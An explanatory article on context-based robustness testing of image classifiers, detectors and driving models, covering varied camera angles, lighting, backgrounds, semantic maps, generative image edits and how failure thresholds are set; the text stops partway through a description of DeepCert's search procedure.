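# Context-Based Robustness Testing of Deep Learning Models

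## What context-based robustness testing is and where it came from

Context-based robustness testing examines a trained machine-learning model, usually one that interprets images. A tester varies the circumstances of a scene, such as the camera angle, lighting, weather or background, and records where the model stops working. The label goes back to work by Abdullah Hamdi, Matthias Müller and Bernard Ghanem at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. KAUST's *Testing the blind spots in artificial intelligence* described their work as a "context-based approach" in August 2019. The researchers themselves wrote of "semantic" robustness, because the things they varied have a meaning that a person can put into words.

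For the simplest case in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) put a 3D model of a teapot in the middle of a virtual scene, moved a virtual camera round it in a full circle, and recorded how confident several image classifiers were that the picture showed a teapot. A small turn of the camera reduced the confidence of one classifier, Google's InceptionV3, from 100% to almost 0%. Researchers in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle.

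The comparison with people is a single line in a figure caption that doesn't give the number of viewers, so it is closer to an anecdote than a measurement. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled version in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, without any background, and had 24 people and a dozen models choose between two names for each picture. With unlimited time, people named 98.9% of the rotated objects correctly. The best of five networks built only for vision scored 70.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Nearly half of the rotated pictures had been included because another network, EfficientNet, failed on them, which biases the test against networks. On the other half, people still scored close to 100% and the best vision network reached 82%. People who had only 40 or 150 milliseconds to look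 dropped towards the networks' level. With unlimited time, people did better than most 2024 models, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched them at 97.7%.

### Classifiers, scores and averages

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. A training algorithm adjusts millions of numerical weights until the program's outputs match the labels on a large collection of pictures. The classifiers in the teapot experiment were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and gives every box a label and a confidence score.

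For each category j, a classifier computes a raw number a_j. A function called softmax then turns the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

l_j = exp(a_j) / (exp(a_1) + ... + exp(a_K))

Here K is the number of categories. The score for "teapot" is the number that fell from 100% to almost 0%. People usually call this score the model's confidence, but a high score doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 objects from road traffic in random positions, and Inception-v3 produced wrong labels with a score above 0.7 in 797 of its 1,000 categories.

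Developers mostly judge a classifier by its average test accuracy, the share of pictures outside the training set that it labels correctly. For Inception-v3 on ImageNet, this is 77.45%. Conditions that are rare in the test set hardly affect the average. If 2% of the test pictures show their object from directly above and the classifier fails on all of them, this lowers its average accuracy by only two points, but the same classifier would never work on a ceiling camera. A set of conditions where a model fails systematically despite a good average is a blind spot. Developers are also likely to miss it when the test and training photographs come from the same source, because an angle that photographers seldom choose is then rare in both.

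Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.23% of their renderings in ordinary views, which was better than its ImageNet average. When they chose rotations and positions at random, it labelled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of cases. This figure measures how small a share of all possible poses the classifier could handle. It does not estimate accuracy on a road, because the random poses include upside-down buses and objects far from the camera.

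Image classifiers have since improved considerably. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found very large networks trained on very large datasets "quite robust" to unusual poses. According to Ollikka and colleagues, EfficientNet, trained using 300 million images, failed on 14.5% of random rotations. Alcorn and colleagues also varied distance and position in their random poses, so the two failure rates are not directly comparable. Viewpoint still affects newer general-purpose vision models. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that performance typically declines as the view moves away from the reference views, with substantial declines for SigLIP2 and TIPS.

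The clearest recent examples of models that score well on average but do badly in a particular context come from robotics. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. One of them, UniVLA, completed 95.2% of the standard tasks, but 80.0% with a changed background and 4.3% with a changed camera viewpoint. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar but smaller drop for ABot-M0, which completed 96.75% of the standard tasks, 94.92% under changed lighting and 65.67% under changed camera viewpoints. *RoboSeed* also cautions that the kinds of change differ in difficulty. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing a large change of viewpoint with a faint change of lighting.

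### The test as a function

Hamdi and Ghanem write the whole procedure as one function:

f(u) = C_z(R(S_z, u)), with 0 ≤ f(u) ≤ 1

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. S_z is the 3D shape of an object of class z, here a teapot. The letter u stands for the chosen conditions, which can be any describable properties of the scene or of how a camera captures it. For the teapot, u is a single number, the horizontal angle of the camera (its azimuth). If the tester also varies the camera's height, u becomes a pair of numbers, and varying light or distance adds more. R is a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a 3D scene. C_z is the score that the classifier gives to class z for that picture. The tester picks u, renders the object, records the score for the correct class, and repeats with another u. Hamdi and Ghanem used 180 camera positions for the teapot, one every two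 degrees. They call plots of f over one or two conditions semantic maps.

The shape and the class stay fixed while u varies, so any difference between two values of f must come from the conditions. Nobody has to label the pictures, because the tester chose the object. Computing f requires only the model's output, so the test works without access to the model's internals, although some of the search methods built on f use the model's gradients.

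Because the shape is held fixed, the teapot curve describes only one teapot, and a pot with a longer spout might give a different curve. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore repeated the exercise with 100 shapes from ten classes. The function also returns only the score for z, so it doesn't show which wrong label the classifier chose instead. With 1,000 categories, a score of 0.3 may still be the highest, which would make the classifier's answer right, but a score of almost 0 means the answer is wrong.

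The model does not have to be a classifier for the formula to apply. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) applies the same idea to an object detector, to a driving program in a simulated town and to a racing drone. For the driving program, the score is the average success over five drives with different start and end points.

### Scene conditions and pixel perturbations

When the KAUST group began, researchers commonly tested robustness with pixel perturbations. The attacker starts from a picture x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for another picture x', as close to x as possible, that receives a different label. Usually x' = x + δ, where δ is a set of small changes, one for each pixel value. The underlying scene does not change. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values to adjust, while the teapot test adjusts one angle.

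Hamdi and colleagues treat the pixel attack as a special case of their scheme, in which the conditions are the noise on each pixel. An engineer can describe a failing u in plain words ("camera high and behind the car") and act on it, for example by collecting photographs from that angle, whereas a failing δ is a pattern of noise that usually nobody can interpret.

The group's main argument for testing scene conditions is that pixel attacks are, as Hamdi and colleagues write, "less likely to naturally occur" than changes in camera viewpoint, lighting or street layout. This is plausible, because an optimisation procedure computes the perturbation δ against a particular network, and a camera will not produce the same pattern by accident. But cameras do produce blur and noise, so the two kinds of test are less distinct than the argument suggests. Fei and colleagues include sensor noise among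 their seven kinds of change, and it cut one robot model's success rate from 95.3% to 51.4%.

The argument is also only comparative. A condition can be far more likely than a computed noise pattern and still be very rare. Neither KAUST paper measures how often the failing conditions arise in use, and this can't be calculated from f, which gives the score at u but not how often u occurs. Alcorn and colleagues went further by finding real photographs on the internet, including one of an overturned school bus, that Inception-v3 also got wrong. The photographs show that such scenes exist, but not how common they are. Alcorn and colleagues also point to a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, but they say only that this view "might be" outside what the system had learned.

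Pixel attacks instead concern what a deliberate opponent could do. If someone can alter a picture before it reaches the classifier, it does not matter how often that alteration occurs naturally, because the opponent will make it happen. This does not mean that every pixel attack deserves study. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for the sake of security should give at least one convincing example of a situation in which those rules would apply. This is a complaint about realism, much like KAUST's, but from the security side.

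An attacker can also exploit scene conditions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the experiment of Alcorn and colleagues as an attack by someone who can turn the object to any pose and has full access to the network. It places the experiment on the boundary between robustness to attack and generalisation to unfamiliar inputs. The same image of an overturned bus could result from an accident or an attack. Scene conditions are the better choice for a tester worried about accidents, as the KAUST group was, but they do not replace pixel attacks for testing systems that people may attack.

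### Two meanings of "context" and of "prediction"

In the KAUST article, context means the circumstances in which a camera captures an object, such as orientation, lighting and weather. Elsewhere in computer vision, the word often means an object's surroundings within the picture. Route Fifty's *Thwarting adversarial AI with context awareness* (2020) gives the example of a stop sign, which usually stands near a crossing and a street name, whereas a speed limit sign tends to stand at the roadside with neither nearby. A model that uses these surroundings as a clue may recognise the sign more reliably.

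When a tester changes the background, both senses of "context" apply, and the score may fall either because the object has become harder to pick out or because a helpful clue has gone. Alcorn and colleagues rendered their objects against a plain background to avoid this ambiguity, since earlier studies had found that classifiers can sometimes label a picture correctly after the object has been removed. Ollikka and colleagues also left the background out, and they use "context-based reasoning" for what they wanted to exclude, which is nearly the opposite of KAUST's usage.

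KAUST writes that its researchers can "predict situations in which artificial intelligence might fail". This means that they can name conditions in which a given model does badly, such as a particular range of camera angles. Forecasting how well the model will do in a new place is a different task. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues, 2021) attempts this for a pedestrian detector, using the model's results under each condition and an estimate of how often each condition occurs in the new place. Without such an estimate, a tester may correctly predict that a detector will miss people in the road at night but have no basis for saying that it will miss one in five pedestrians in a particular city.

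### The KAUST papers and their neighbours

Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem first posted *SADA* in December 2018. Its method trains one neural network to propose conditions in which another fails. Hamdi and Ghanem followed in April 2019 with the paper that contains the teapot, the function f and the semantic maps. KAUST's article that August covered both papers and credited the team with "risk" maps. The term overstates what the maps show, because risk ordinarily combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it does, and the maps in the paper show only a model's score.

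Alcorn and colleagues had posted their study of strange poses in November 2018, a month before *SADA*, and Hamdi and Ghanem cite it as concurrent work with similar findings. They also cite Zeng and colleagues, who attacked classifiers by altering lighting and the surfaces of objects, Engstrom and colleagues, who only shifted and rotated flat pictures, and Dreossi and colleagues, who used altered scenes to train self-driving systems. The KAUST papers present their focus on whole regions of failure as new, since others had mostly looked for single failing pictures. The difference is one of degree, because Alcorn and colleagues also plotted how the classification of 15 vehicles changed as they tilted and rolled them. Those plots served mainly to build intuition, whereas Hamdi and Ghanem computed the boundaries of the regions and compared networks by the size of those regions.

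## Choosing the conditions, producing the images and defining failure

Before running the model, a tester chooses which conditions to vary and how far, how to produce the images, and which results to count as failures. These choices partly determine the size and shape of a failing region.

### Conditions and their ranges

To test YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018, Hamdi and colleagues put one object in the middle of a virtual street scene and varied eight numbers that affect detection and often vary in practice. One is the distance from the camera to the object. Four are the azimuth and pitch (how steeply it points up or down) angles of the camera and the lamp. The other three are apparently the red, green and blue values of the object's colour, since in a follow-up experiment they fixed the distance and colour and varied only the four angles. The lamp's strength and the object's semi-metallic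 material stayed the same, and the object was always in the centre of the picture, so the test can't show whether YOLOv3 has trouble with dim light or with objects at the edge of the frame.

For the driving program, they varied the camera's height, the camera's pitch and the weather, chosen from settings such as "clear noon" and "cloudy after rain". They varied only three conditions because each measurement took 15 minutes. For the racing drone, they changed the track's layout instead of its appearance, by moving three to five points that determine its shape.

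The range tested for each condition affects the measured failure rate. Suppose a classifier fails only when the camera is more than 60 degrees above the horizon. A tester who samples angles evenly from 0 to 90 degrees will find failures in a third of the pictures. With a range of 0 to 70 degrees the failure rate is about 14%, and with 0 to 60 degrees it is zero, although the classifier is the same each time. The narrow range may suit a dashboard camera, but someone who wants to install ceiling cameras would draw the wrong conclusion from the zero. A range that extends far beyond normal use makes the failure rate higher than it would be in normal use, as with the upside-down buses that Alcorn and colleagues rendered.

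Ranges also influence which condition looks most important. The driving program performed well in different weather but badly after small changes in camera position, probably because its developers had trained it in several kinds of weather but with one fixed camera. If Hamdi and colleagues had included a snowstorm and let the camera move by only a centimetre, weather might have looked more important. They also rescaled their conditions to run from −1 to 1. This prevents the choice of units from distorting a search, but an engineer can do little with a failure at 0.8 without knowing how many degrees or metres that is.

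Leaving out a condition can also distort the results. In one experiment, Hamdi and colleagues randomly varied the camera and lamp angles around a detailed 3D model of a motorbike, and YOLOv3 failed on 13.2% of the pictures. In another, they kept the lamp fixed and put a pole that covered 15% of the picture between the camera and the same motorbike, and the failure rate was 39.6%. A test without obstructions would have missed most of these failures, although the two rates aren't directly comparable because the lighting differed. For a simple car model, the failure rate fell from 70.4% to 58.0% with the pole, probably because of the lighting, since a pole is unlikely to make a car easier to recognise.

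A tester who omits one condition can also blame a failure on the wrong one. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, on computer renderings of 16 kinds of object. It recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside of the mug was visible. The missing coffee could explain this as well as the viewpoint, because the rendered mug was empty and mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee. To check, the researchers filled the virtual mug with mixtures of coffee, milk and water. ResNet-18 gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when there was coffee in the mug.

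Sometimes a failure appears only when two conditions coincide. ResNet-18 was generally very accurate on an orange at double size but failed at that size against one brightly lit mountain background. A tester who varied size and background one at a time could easily have missed this.

Backgrounds are also hard to order because they have no natural scale. Liao and Chen (2025), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, build one from data on which objects tend to occur together. They choose background scenes at different distances from the target image, so that the test includes both likely and unlikely surroundings. They report that this balances variety and agreement among human annotators better than choosing backgrounds at random.

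Other conditions don't belong in a test because they change the right answer. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It then varies only things that are irrelevant to the requirement, such as the colour of the vehicle in front. If the requirement were that a car must not pass a stopped school bus, turning the bus into a saloon car would make the test meaningless. Experts in the field judge what is irrelevant. O'Brien and colleagues instead choose conditions by how well they predict accuracy.

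### Renderers and driving simulators

With a 3D renderer, a tester can set every condition exactly and be sure of the label. Hamdi and colleagues used Blender, which is free, to make 240,000 pictures of 12 kinds of object. Hamdi and Ghanem rendered their teapot with the Neural Mesh Renderer, which is less realistic but differentiable. Because it is differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change in a condition would affect the picture and the model's score, and then adjust the conditions to lower the score. With Blender, a tester has to render another picture to see the effect of a change.

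Leclerc and colleagues built their testing software, 3DB, on Blender, which they considered a good balance of ease of use, realism and speed. The user supplies 3D models of objects and environments, lists the conditions to vary and chooses how to go through the combinations. 3DB then renders the scenes, records the model's outputs and shows which conditions are associated with errors. Users can also write code to add new conditions. The coffee experiment took one author less than a day from idea to result.

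Testers can easily render more images to follow up a surprising result. ResNet-18 recognised the mug best in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst in indoor and city scenes, where one would expect to find a mug, but earlier studies had found that ImageNet classifiers rely on familiar surroundings. Leclerc and colleagues then measured how many edges each of their 408 backgrounds contained, and found that ResNet-18 made more mistakes in front of cluttered ones. The main drawback of rendering is that somebody has to find or scan a good 3D model of every object, and Leclerc and colleagues tested 16 categories, while ImageNet has 1,000.

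Single pictures aren't enough for testing a driving program, because each steering decision changes the camera's next view. Hamdi and colleagues therefore scored whole drives in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. This is much slower than scoring single pictures, and their 1,000 combinations of conditions took 15 minutes each, or 250 hours of computing. The detection test used 20,000 pictures for each kind of object. A simulator can also vary only what its developers have built into it, and its pictures may look artificial. *DESIGNATE*, the method in *Search based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN enhanced Simulations* (2025), makes simulated pictures more realistic with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. However, the GAN may also alter something the tester wanted to keep.

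### Photographs taken to a plan

Real photographs avoid doubts about realism. For ObjectNet, a 2019 test set, Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects at home, with the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint specified in advance. The photographer has the object at hand, so the label is about as certain as for a rendered image.

Photographs give much coarser control over the conditions, though, and each additional one takes somebody's time. When Leclerc and colleagues recreated ten rendered scenes per object in a real room, they had to place each object by hand and write a phone app to line up the camera with the rendering. Some scenes are too dangerous or remote to photograph on demand, such as a pedestrian in front of a moving car or a dust storm on Mars. Every model is also tested on the same photographs, which makes models easy to compare, but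 the photographs may not include the conditions in which a particular model fails.

### Editing pictures with generative models

A third option is to have a generative model, a network that produces images, change one thing in an existing picture. This doesn't require a 3D model, and the result can look almost like a photograph. However, it's harder to make sure that only the intended condition changes and that the original label still applies.

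Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, changed the numbers inside the layers of a GAN as it generated ImageNet-like pictures. Changes in early layers affect large features, such as the shape of a building, while changes in late layers affect fine ones, such as the texture of a brick. The researchers searched for the smallest change that made a classifier give a particular wrong answer. In one example, a picture of a volcano gained a darker sky, some lava and a rocky outcrop, and the classifier labelled it "goldfish".

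Tests with this method showed that, surprisingly, training a classifier to resist pixel attacks made it more sensitive to large-scale changes in the scene. In the first six layers, an ordinary ResNet-50 withstood changes with an average size of 89 before it gave the wrong answer, while two versions trained to resist pixel attacks withstood only 33 and 29. However, the tester can choose only how coarse a change is, not specific content such as snow, and someone has to look at each picture afterwards to say what changed.

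*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) gets more control by editing captions. The program writes a caption for a photograph, for example a hockey puck on a wooden table. A language model then changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium (a photograph might become a painting). The program discards changes that are too close in meaning to the correct label, since these might replace the object the classifier should recognise. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption. To preserve the rest of the picture, the program works out which noise would produce the original photograph and starts the redrawing from that noise. Finally, it checks that the picture has changed in the same direction as the caption.

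The diffusion model sometimes changes more of the image than the edited caption requires. When the language model changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the diffusion model also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. If a classifier failed on such a picture, a tester could not tell which change was responsible. The method also can't cover conditions that are hard to put into words.

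SeFaR, which Mozumder and colleagues released in August 2026, adds a way of finding out which conditions matter. It builds on *rbt4dnn* (2025), a method for generating test images from written requirements. The tester starts with pictures x for which the model N meets a requirement, and edits a condition f to get a new picture x' = Δ(x, f). The model is robust to f if the following always holds:

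if φ_x(x) ⇒ φ_y(N(x)), then φ_x(x') ⇒ φ_y(N(x'))

Here φ_x is the situation that the requirement describes ("a vehicle is close in front") and φ_y is the behaviour it demands ("do not accelerate"). In words, a model that behaves correctly before an irrelevant edit should still do so afterwards. SeFaR looks for exceptions in four steps:

1. An expert arranges the irrelevant conditions in trees, from general to specific. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and colour branches into black, green and blue. The expert can leave a branch open for conditions that nobody has thought of.
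2. An image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, makes ten edited versions of each of 100 starting pictures for each condition. SeFaR runs the model under test on all 1,000 and keeps those on which it breaks the requirement.
3. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, compares each failing picture with its original and describes the differences. A clustering program then groups descriptions that mean the same, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and ranks the groups by size.
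4. SeFaR drops or postpones conditions that cause few or no failures, and repeats the process further down the tree for the others. In one test it added teal, which was not in the expert's tree.

For a driving network that must not accelerate towards a nearby vehicle, making the vehicle green led to failures in 39.7% of tests, making it blue in 11.3% and making it a truck in 10.5%. A green truck led to failures in 25.5%, fewer than green alone, so the effects of conditions don't simply add up. For a network that finds big rocks in pictures from Mars rovers, dust storms led to failures in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare led to none.

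Mozumder and colleagues report an average failure rate of 16.3% after excluding several combinations of requirement and condition that produced no failures, so the average over everything they tried must be lower. Some labels may also be wrong, because SeFaR assumes that an edit preserves the situation in the requirement. The researchers checked this with other networks and found that it held for 93.4% of the edited pictures. If an edit removes a green light, a car that doesn't accelerate is behaving correctly, but the test counts a failure.

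This can't explain the largest effects. When SeFaR changed the background of pictures with a green light and a clear road, only 36.3% of tests passed, although the checking network found the required situation in 84.3% of the pictures. Even if every rejected picture caused a false alarm, almost half of all the tests would still be failures. Mozumder and colleagues inspected some of the rejected pictures and concluded that the checking network was too strict. But they mention that the green light wasn't always clearly visible even in the starting picture, and in that case it's unclear what the car should do.

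The driving images are also further from reality than they look. The network under test learned to drive in CARLA, and the starting images came from a generative model that imitates CARLA's scenes. The Mars images, in contrast, are edits of real photographs.

### When a result counts as a failure

Hamdi and colleagues count a test result as a failure when its score is at or below a threshold ε, which they set at 0.3 for object detection, 0.6 for driving and 0.7 for drone racing. The detection score is YOLOv3's highest confidence in the correct class, so an image can score well even if the predicted box is in the wrong place.

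Since a low score for the right class can still be the highest, low confidence and a wrong answer don't always coincide, as these invented scores for five pictures of a teapot show:

| Picture | Score for "teapot" | Highest score for another class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.03 | right |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | right |
| C | 0.25 | 0.10 | right |
| D | 0.40 | 0.55 | wrong |
| E | 0.05 | 0.80 | wrong |

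With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier fails on C and E. If only wrong answers count as failures, it fails on D and E. The failure rate is 40% either way, but the pictures differ, so a tester would attribute the failures to different conditions. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces the rate to 20%, and raising it to 0.5 increases the rate to 80%.

The better definition depends on how people will use the model. Developers usually set a detector to discard boxes below a certain confidence, so a low score often means that the system misses the object. For a classifier that reports just its top answer, only a wrong answer matters. Hamdi and colleagues allow for this in their general scheme. For classifiers, they subtract the highest score of any other class from the score of the correct class and count a failure when the difference is zero or less. The difference is positive for pictures A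 to C and negative for D and E.

Each driving score is based on five drives, so it can take only six values. At a threshold of 0.6, three successful drives out of five count as a failure and four as a success. Any threshold from 0.6 up to just below 0.8 would give the same results, but at 0.8 a single unsuccessful drive would be enough for a failure.

The choice of measure can even change whether a model seems to get better or worse. In a comparison test, Prabhu and colleagues replaced a random word in each caption and redrew the pictures to match. The accuracy of the classifier ConvNeXt rose by 0.4 points when only its top answer counted, but fell by 3.4 points when the correct label could be any of its top five. They also measured how much the confidence in the correct class changed, since an edit can alter the confidence without altering the answer. This measure ignores the direction of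 the change, so a background that makes an object easier to recognise also increases the measured value.

A requirement stated in words still needs a threshold. For example, Mozumder and colleagues test the requirement that the car should "not steer to the left", but the network outputs a steering angle, so someone has to decide how small an angle still counts as driving straight.

### Checking the pictures

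Before attributing a failure to a condition, a tester has to check that people can still recognise the object in the picture. If they can't, the label is wrong or at least doubtful. Dunn and colleagues had five people vote on each picture, first without any change and then with it. On average, the judges looked at 192 unchanged pictures for each kind of test and rejected 53, more than a quarter, because they did not show what the GAN should have produced.

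The model should also work on artificial pictures in familiar conditions. For edited photographs, testers can check this by running a picture through the editing program without changing its content. When Prabhu and colleagues did this for four classifiers, no classifier's accuracy changed by more than 0.4 percentage points. Edits that changed the content lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 points, so the program's redrawing alone does not explain the drop.

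However, part of the drop in accuracy might come from edited pictures that no longer match their labels. Fifteen people looked at a sample of 50 edited pictures and, on average, judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the same holds for the whole set, about one picture in 20 no longer matches its label. ConvNeXt labelled 85% of the original photographs correctly, so it could lose about four points on those pictures alone, nearly all of its 4.2-point drop. This is the worst case, and 50 pictures is a small sample, but a label error of 5% is too large when the effect is of a similar size. CLIP fell by 8.0 points from 56%, and mismatched labels could account for less than three of those points.

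In rendered pictures, the quality of the 3D model can affect the failure rate more than the conditions do. Hamdi and colleagues compared simple car and motorbike models from their main experiment, each with a single uniform texture, with detailed ones. With random camera and lamp angles, YOLOv3 failed on 70.4% of the pictures of the simple car and 26.0% of those of the detailed car. For motorbikes, it failed on 53.2% with the simple model, and on 10.4% and 13.2% with two detailed ones. Most of the failures on the simple models were therefore related to the models, not just the angles, and the failure rates in the main experiment are probably too high for real vehicles.

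Leclerc and colleagues checked their 3D models by rendering each in an easy pose on a plain white background. ResNet-18 recognised the baseball in every rendering, although it labels only 66% of ImageNet's baseball photographs correctly. But it recognised the bowl in only 17.5% of renderings, compared with 84.0% of photographs, and the mug in 13.4%, compared with 42.0%. They used the mug to study backgrounds and liquids. Comparisons between backgrounds are still informative, because the mug was the same in all of them, but a failure in a cluttered room is weak evidence that clutter was the cause if the classifier usually fails on a white background too. A tester can leave out any 3D model that the classifier rarely recognises in the plain setting, or report how far the score falls from that setting, although a score that starts near zero can't fall much further.

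## Mapping a model's score over one or two conditions

After choosing the conditions and defining failure, a tester can score the model at every point on a regular grid of condition values and plot the scores as a semantic map. With one condition the map is a curve, like the teapot's, and with two it is a coloured rectangle.

### Making a semantic map

For their two-dimensional maps, Hamdi and Ghanem varied the camera's azimuth and its elevation, which is its angle above the horizontal. They scored a picture at every combination of the two angles on the grid, as they had at each angle for the teapot. Azimuth runs along one side of the map and elevation along the other, and the colour of each point shows the score. The network recognises the object in the blue areas and fails in the red ones.

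The azimuth ran from 0° to 360° and the elevation from −10°, slightly below the object, to 90°, directly above it. Steps of 3° give about 120 azimuths and 34 elevations, or roughly 4,000 pictures per object. With 100 objects and four networks, this came to 1.6 million evaluations.

Hamdi and Ghanem kept only objects with an average ResNet score of at least 0.1 over the whole condition space, because a map of an object that the network never recognises would be red everywhere. This rule may favour ResNet50 slightly in comparisons, because it removes objects that ResNet50 can't recognise but keeps those that are difficult only for another network.

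A rectangle also distorts the sphere of camera positions, much as a flat map distorts the Earth. The left and right edges show the same views, since 0° and 360° are the same azimuth, so a red patch at one edge may continue at the other. Along the top edge the camera looks straight down, and changing the azimuth only rotates the image. Elevations above 60° fill 30% of the rectangle but make up only about 11% of the camera's possible viewing directions. A classifier that fails from above therefore looks worse on the map than in a test with evenly spread viewpoints.

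### Semantic traps

The four networks were AlexNet (2012), VGG-11 (2014), ResNet50 and InceptionV3 (both 2015). Each network produced its own pattern for a given class, which Hamdi and Ghanem compare to a signature. The patterns were also similar, which the researchers attribute to all four networks being trained on ImageNet.

InceptionV3 had very high scores over large parts of its maps, but some of these blue areas contained patches where the score dropped sharply. Hamdi and Ghanem call such patches "semantic traps". They were easier to see on the map of a chair than on that of a cup, which has a simpler shape. InceptionV3 was also the most accurate of the four networks on ImageNet, so a developer choosing by average accuracy would have picked the network with the most conspicuous traps.

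Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that more confident networks tend to have failing regions, or traps, inside their confident regions. They based this on looking at maps of four networks rather than counting traps, so it's better to treat it as an observation about InceptionV3. The maps also don't show what causes a trap, which could be the network's design, its training procedure, or a gap in the training images.

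Engineers often test a system at the limits of its range because many tasks get steadily harder towards those limits. If a detector can find a pedestrian at 50 metres, it can probably find one at 30. But difficulty doesn't rise steadily with camera angle. Suppose a classifier recognises a chair from elevations of 0° and 60° but not from 25° to 35°. A tester who tries only 0° and 60° may conclude that the classifier works at every elevation between them. Adding a test at the midpoint, 30°, would reveal this failure, but it would miss a failure confined to another part of the range.

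Newer models are also less accurate from some viewpoints. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) compares stable viewpoints with unusual ones and with "accidental" ones, which hide an object's three-dimensional shape. On one dataset, CLIP, a 2021 model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, reached 89.6% accuracy from stable viewpoints, 74.0% from unusual ones and 63.2% from accidental ones. These figures are averages over groups of viewpoints, so they don't show whether the bad views form traps.

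### Grid spacing and cost

A grid can reveal a trap only if at least one grid point falls inside it. A square trap 8° wide and 8° high always contains at least four points of a 3° grid. A 30° grid has a (8/30)², or about 7%, chance of hitting it. Even the 3° grid would miss a trap only 1° across about eight times out of nine.

Many standard tests use far fewer steps. ImageNet-C, a common benchmark for noise, blur and similar effects, applies each effect at only five preset strengths. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead drew strengths at random from the whole range and compared networks with 7,718 people on 14 effects. They found weaknesses that the fixed strengths had missed, and a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had suggested. They also point out that the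 same setting can be harder for some pictures than for others. Brightening makes objects harder to see in an already bright picture but can make them easier to see in a dark one.

However, smaller steps soon become expensive. If each of n conditions needs N steps, a full map needs N^n evaluations:

| Conditions | 180 steps each | 10 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 10 |
| 2 | 32,400 | 100 |
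| 3 | 5.8 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1.05 billion | 10,000 |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 100 million |

The column with 180 steps uses the two-degree spacing of the teapot curve. At 1,000 pictures per second, the map with eight conditions would take about 35 million years. Ten steps per condition would cut this to a little over a day, but the azimuths would be 36° apart. Hamdi and colleagues varied eight conditions in their detection test and used 20,000 pictures for each kind of object, which isn't enough for even four steps per condition (4^8 = 65,536).

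A tester could still map the conditions two at a time. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and 28 maps with 180 steps per condition need 907,200 evaluations, fewer than Hamdi and Ghanem ran. But each map keeps the other six conditions fixed at one setting. A failure that requires low light, a high camera and a distant object together will appear in a map of two of those conditions only if the tester happened to fix the third at the right value.

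*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses low-order tests of this kind to estimate a model's scores on the remaining combinations. With three effects at six levels each, including zero, there are 216 combinations. The program runs the 91 in which at most two effects are present and predicts the scores for the other 125. It can miss a failure that occurs only between two levels, because it neither tests nor predicts the strengths in between.

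### DeepCert: accuracy against the strength of an effect

*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) plots a model's accuracy on a large set of labelled photographs against the strength of haze, contrast change or blur, whereas the KAUST maps cover one object from many camera angles. The strength s runs from 0, which leaves the photograph unchanged, to 1. Each effect has its own formula that computes a new pixel value x' from an old value x between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright).

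For haze, the program mixes every pixel with a haze colour C:

x' = (1 − s)x + sC

White haze (C = 1) at strength 0.5 raises a dark pixel's value from 0.2 to 0.6. At strength 1, every pixel has the haze colour.

For contrast, the formula pushes values away from the middle:

x' = (x − 0.5s) / (1 − s), cut off at 0 and 1

A pixel with value 0.5 doesn't change. At strength 0.5, pixels below 0.25 become 0 and those above 0.75 become 1, so the shadows and highlights lose detail.

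Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of that pixel and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, and a higher s widens the curve, which gives distant neighbours more weight.

These formulas are simplifications. DeepCert's haze is equally thick everywhere, whereas real haze hides distant objects more than near ones. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, used depth information from stereo cameras to simulate haze and poor focus more realistically. They found cases in which barely perceptible changes made performance collapse. They could sometimes predict robustness to these effects without the depth data, which gives some support to simpler simulations. Uniform haze is probably less of a problem for close-up pictures of traffic signs than for street scenes, because the whole sign is at nearly the same distance.

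DeepCert then searches for the strength at which each photograph's label changes from right to wrong:

1. Check that the model labels the original photograph correctly. If it doesn't, record a strength of 0.
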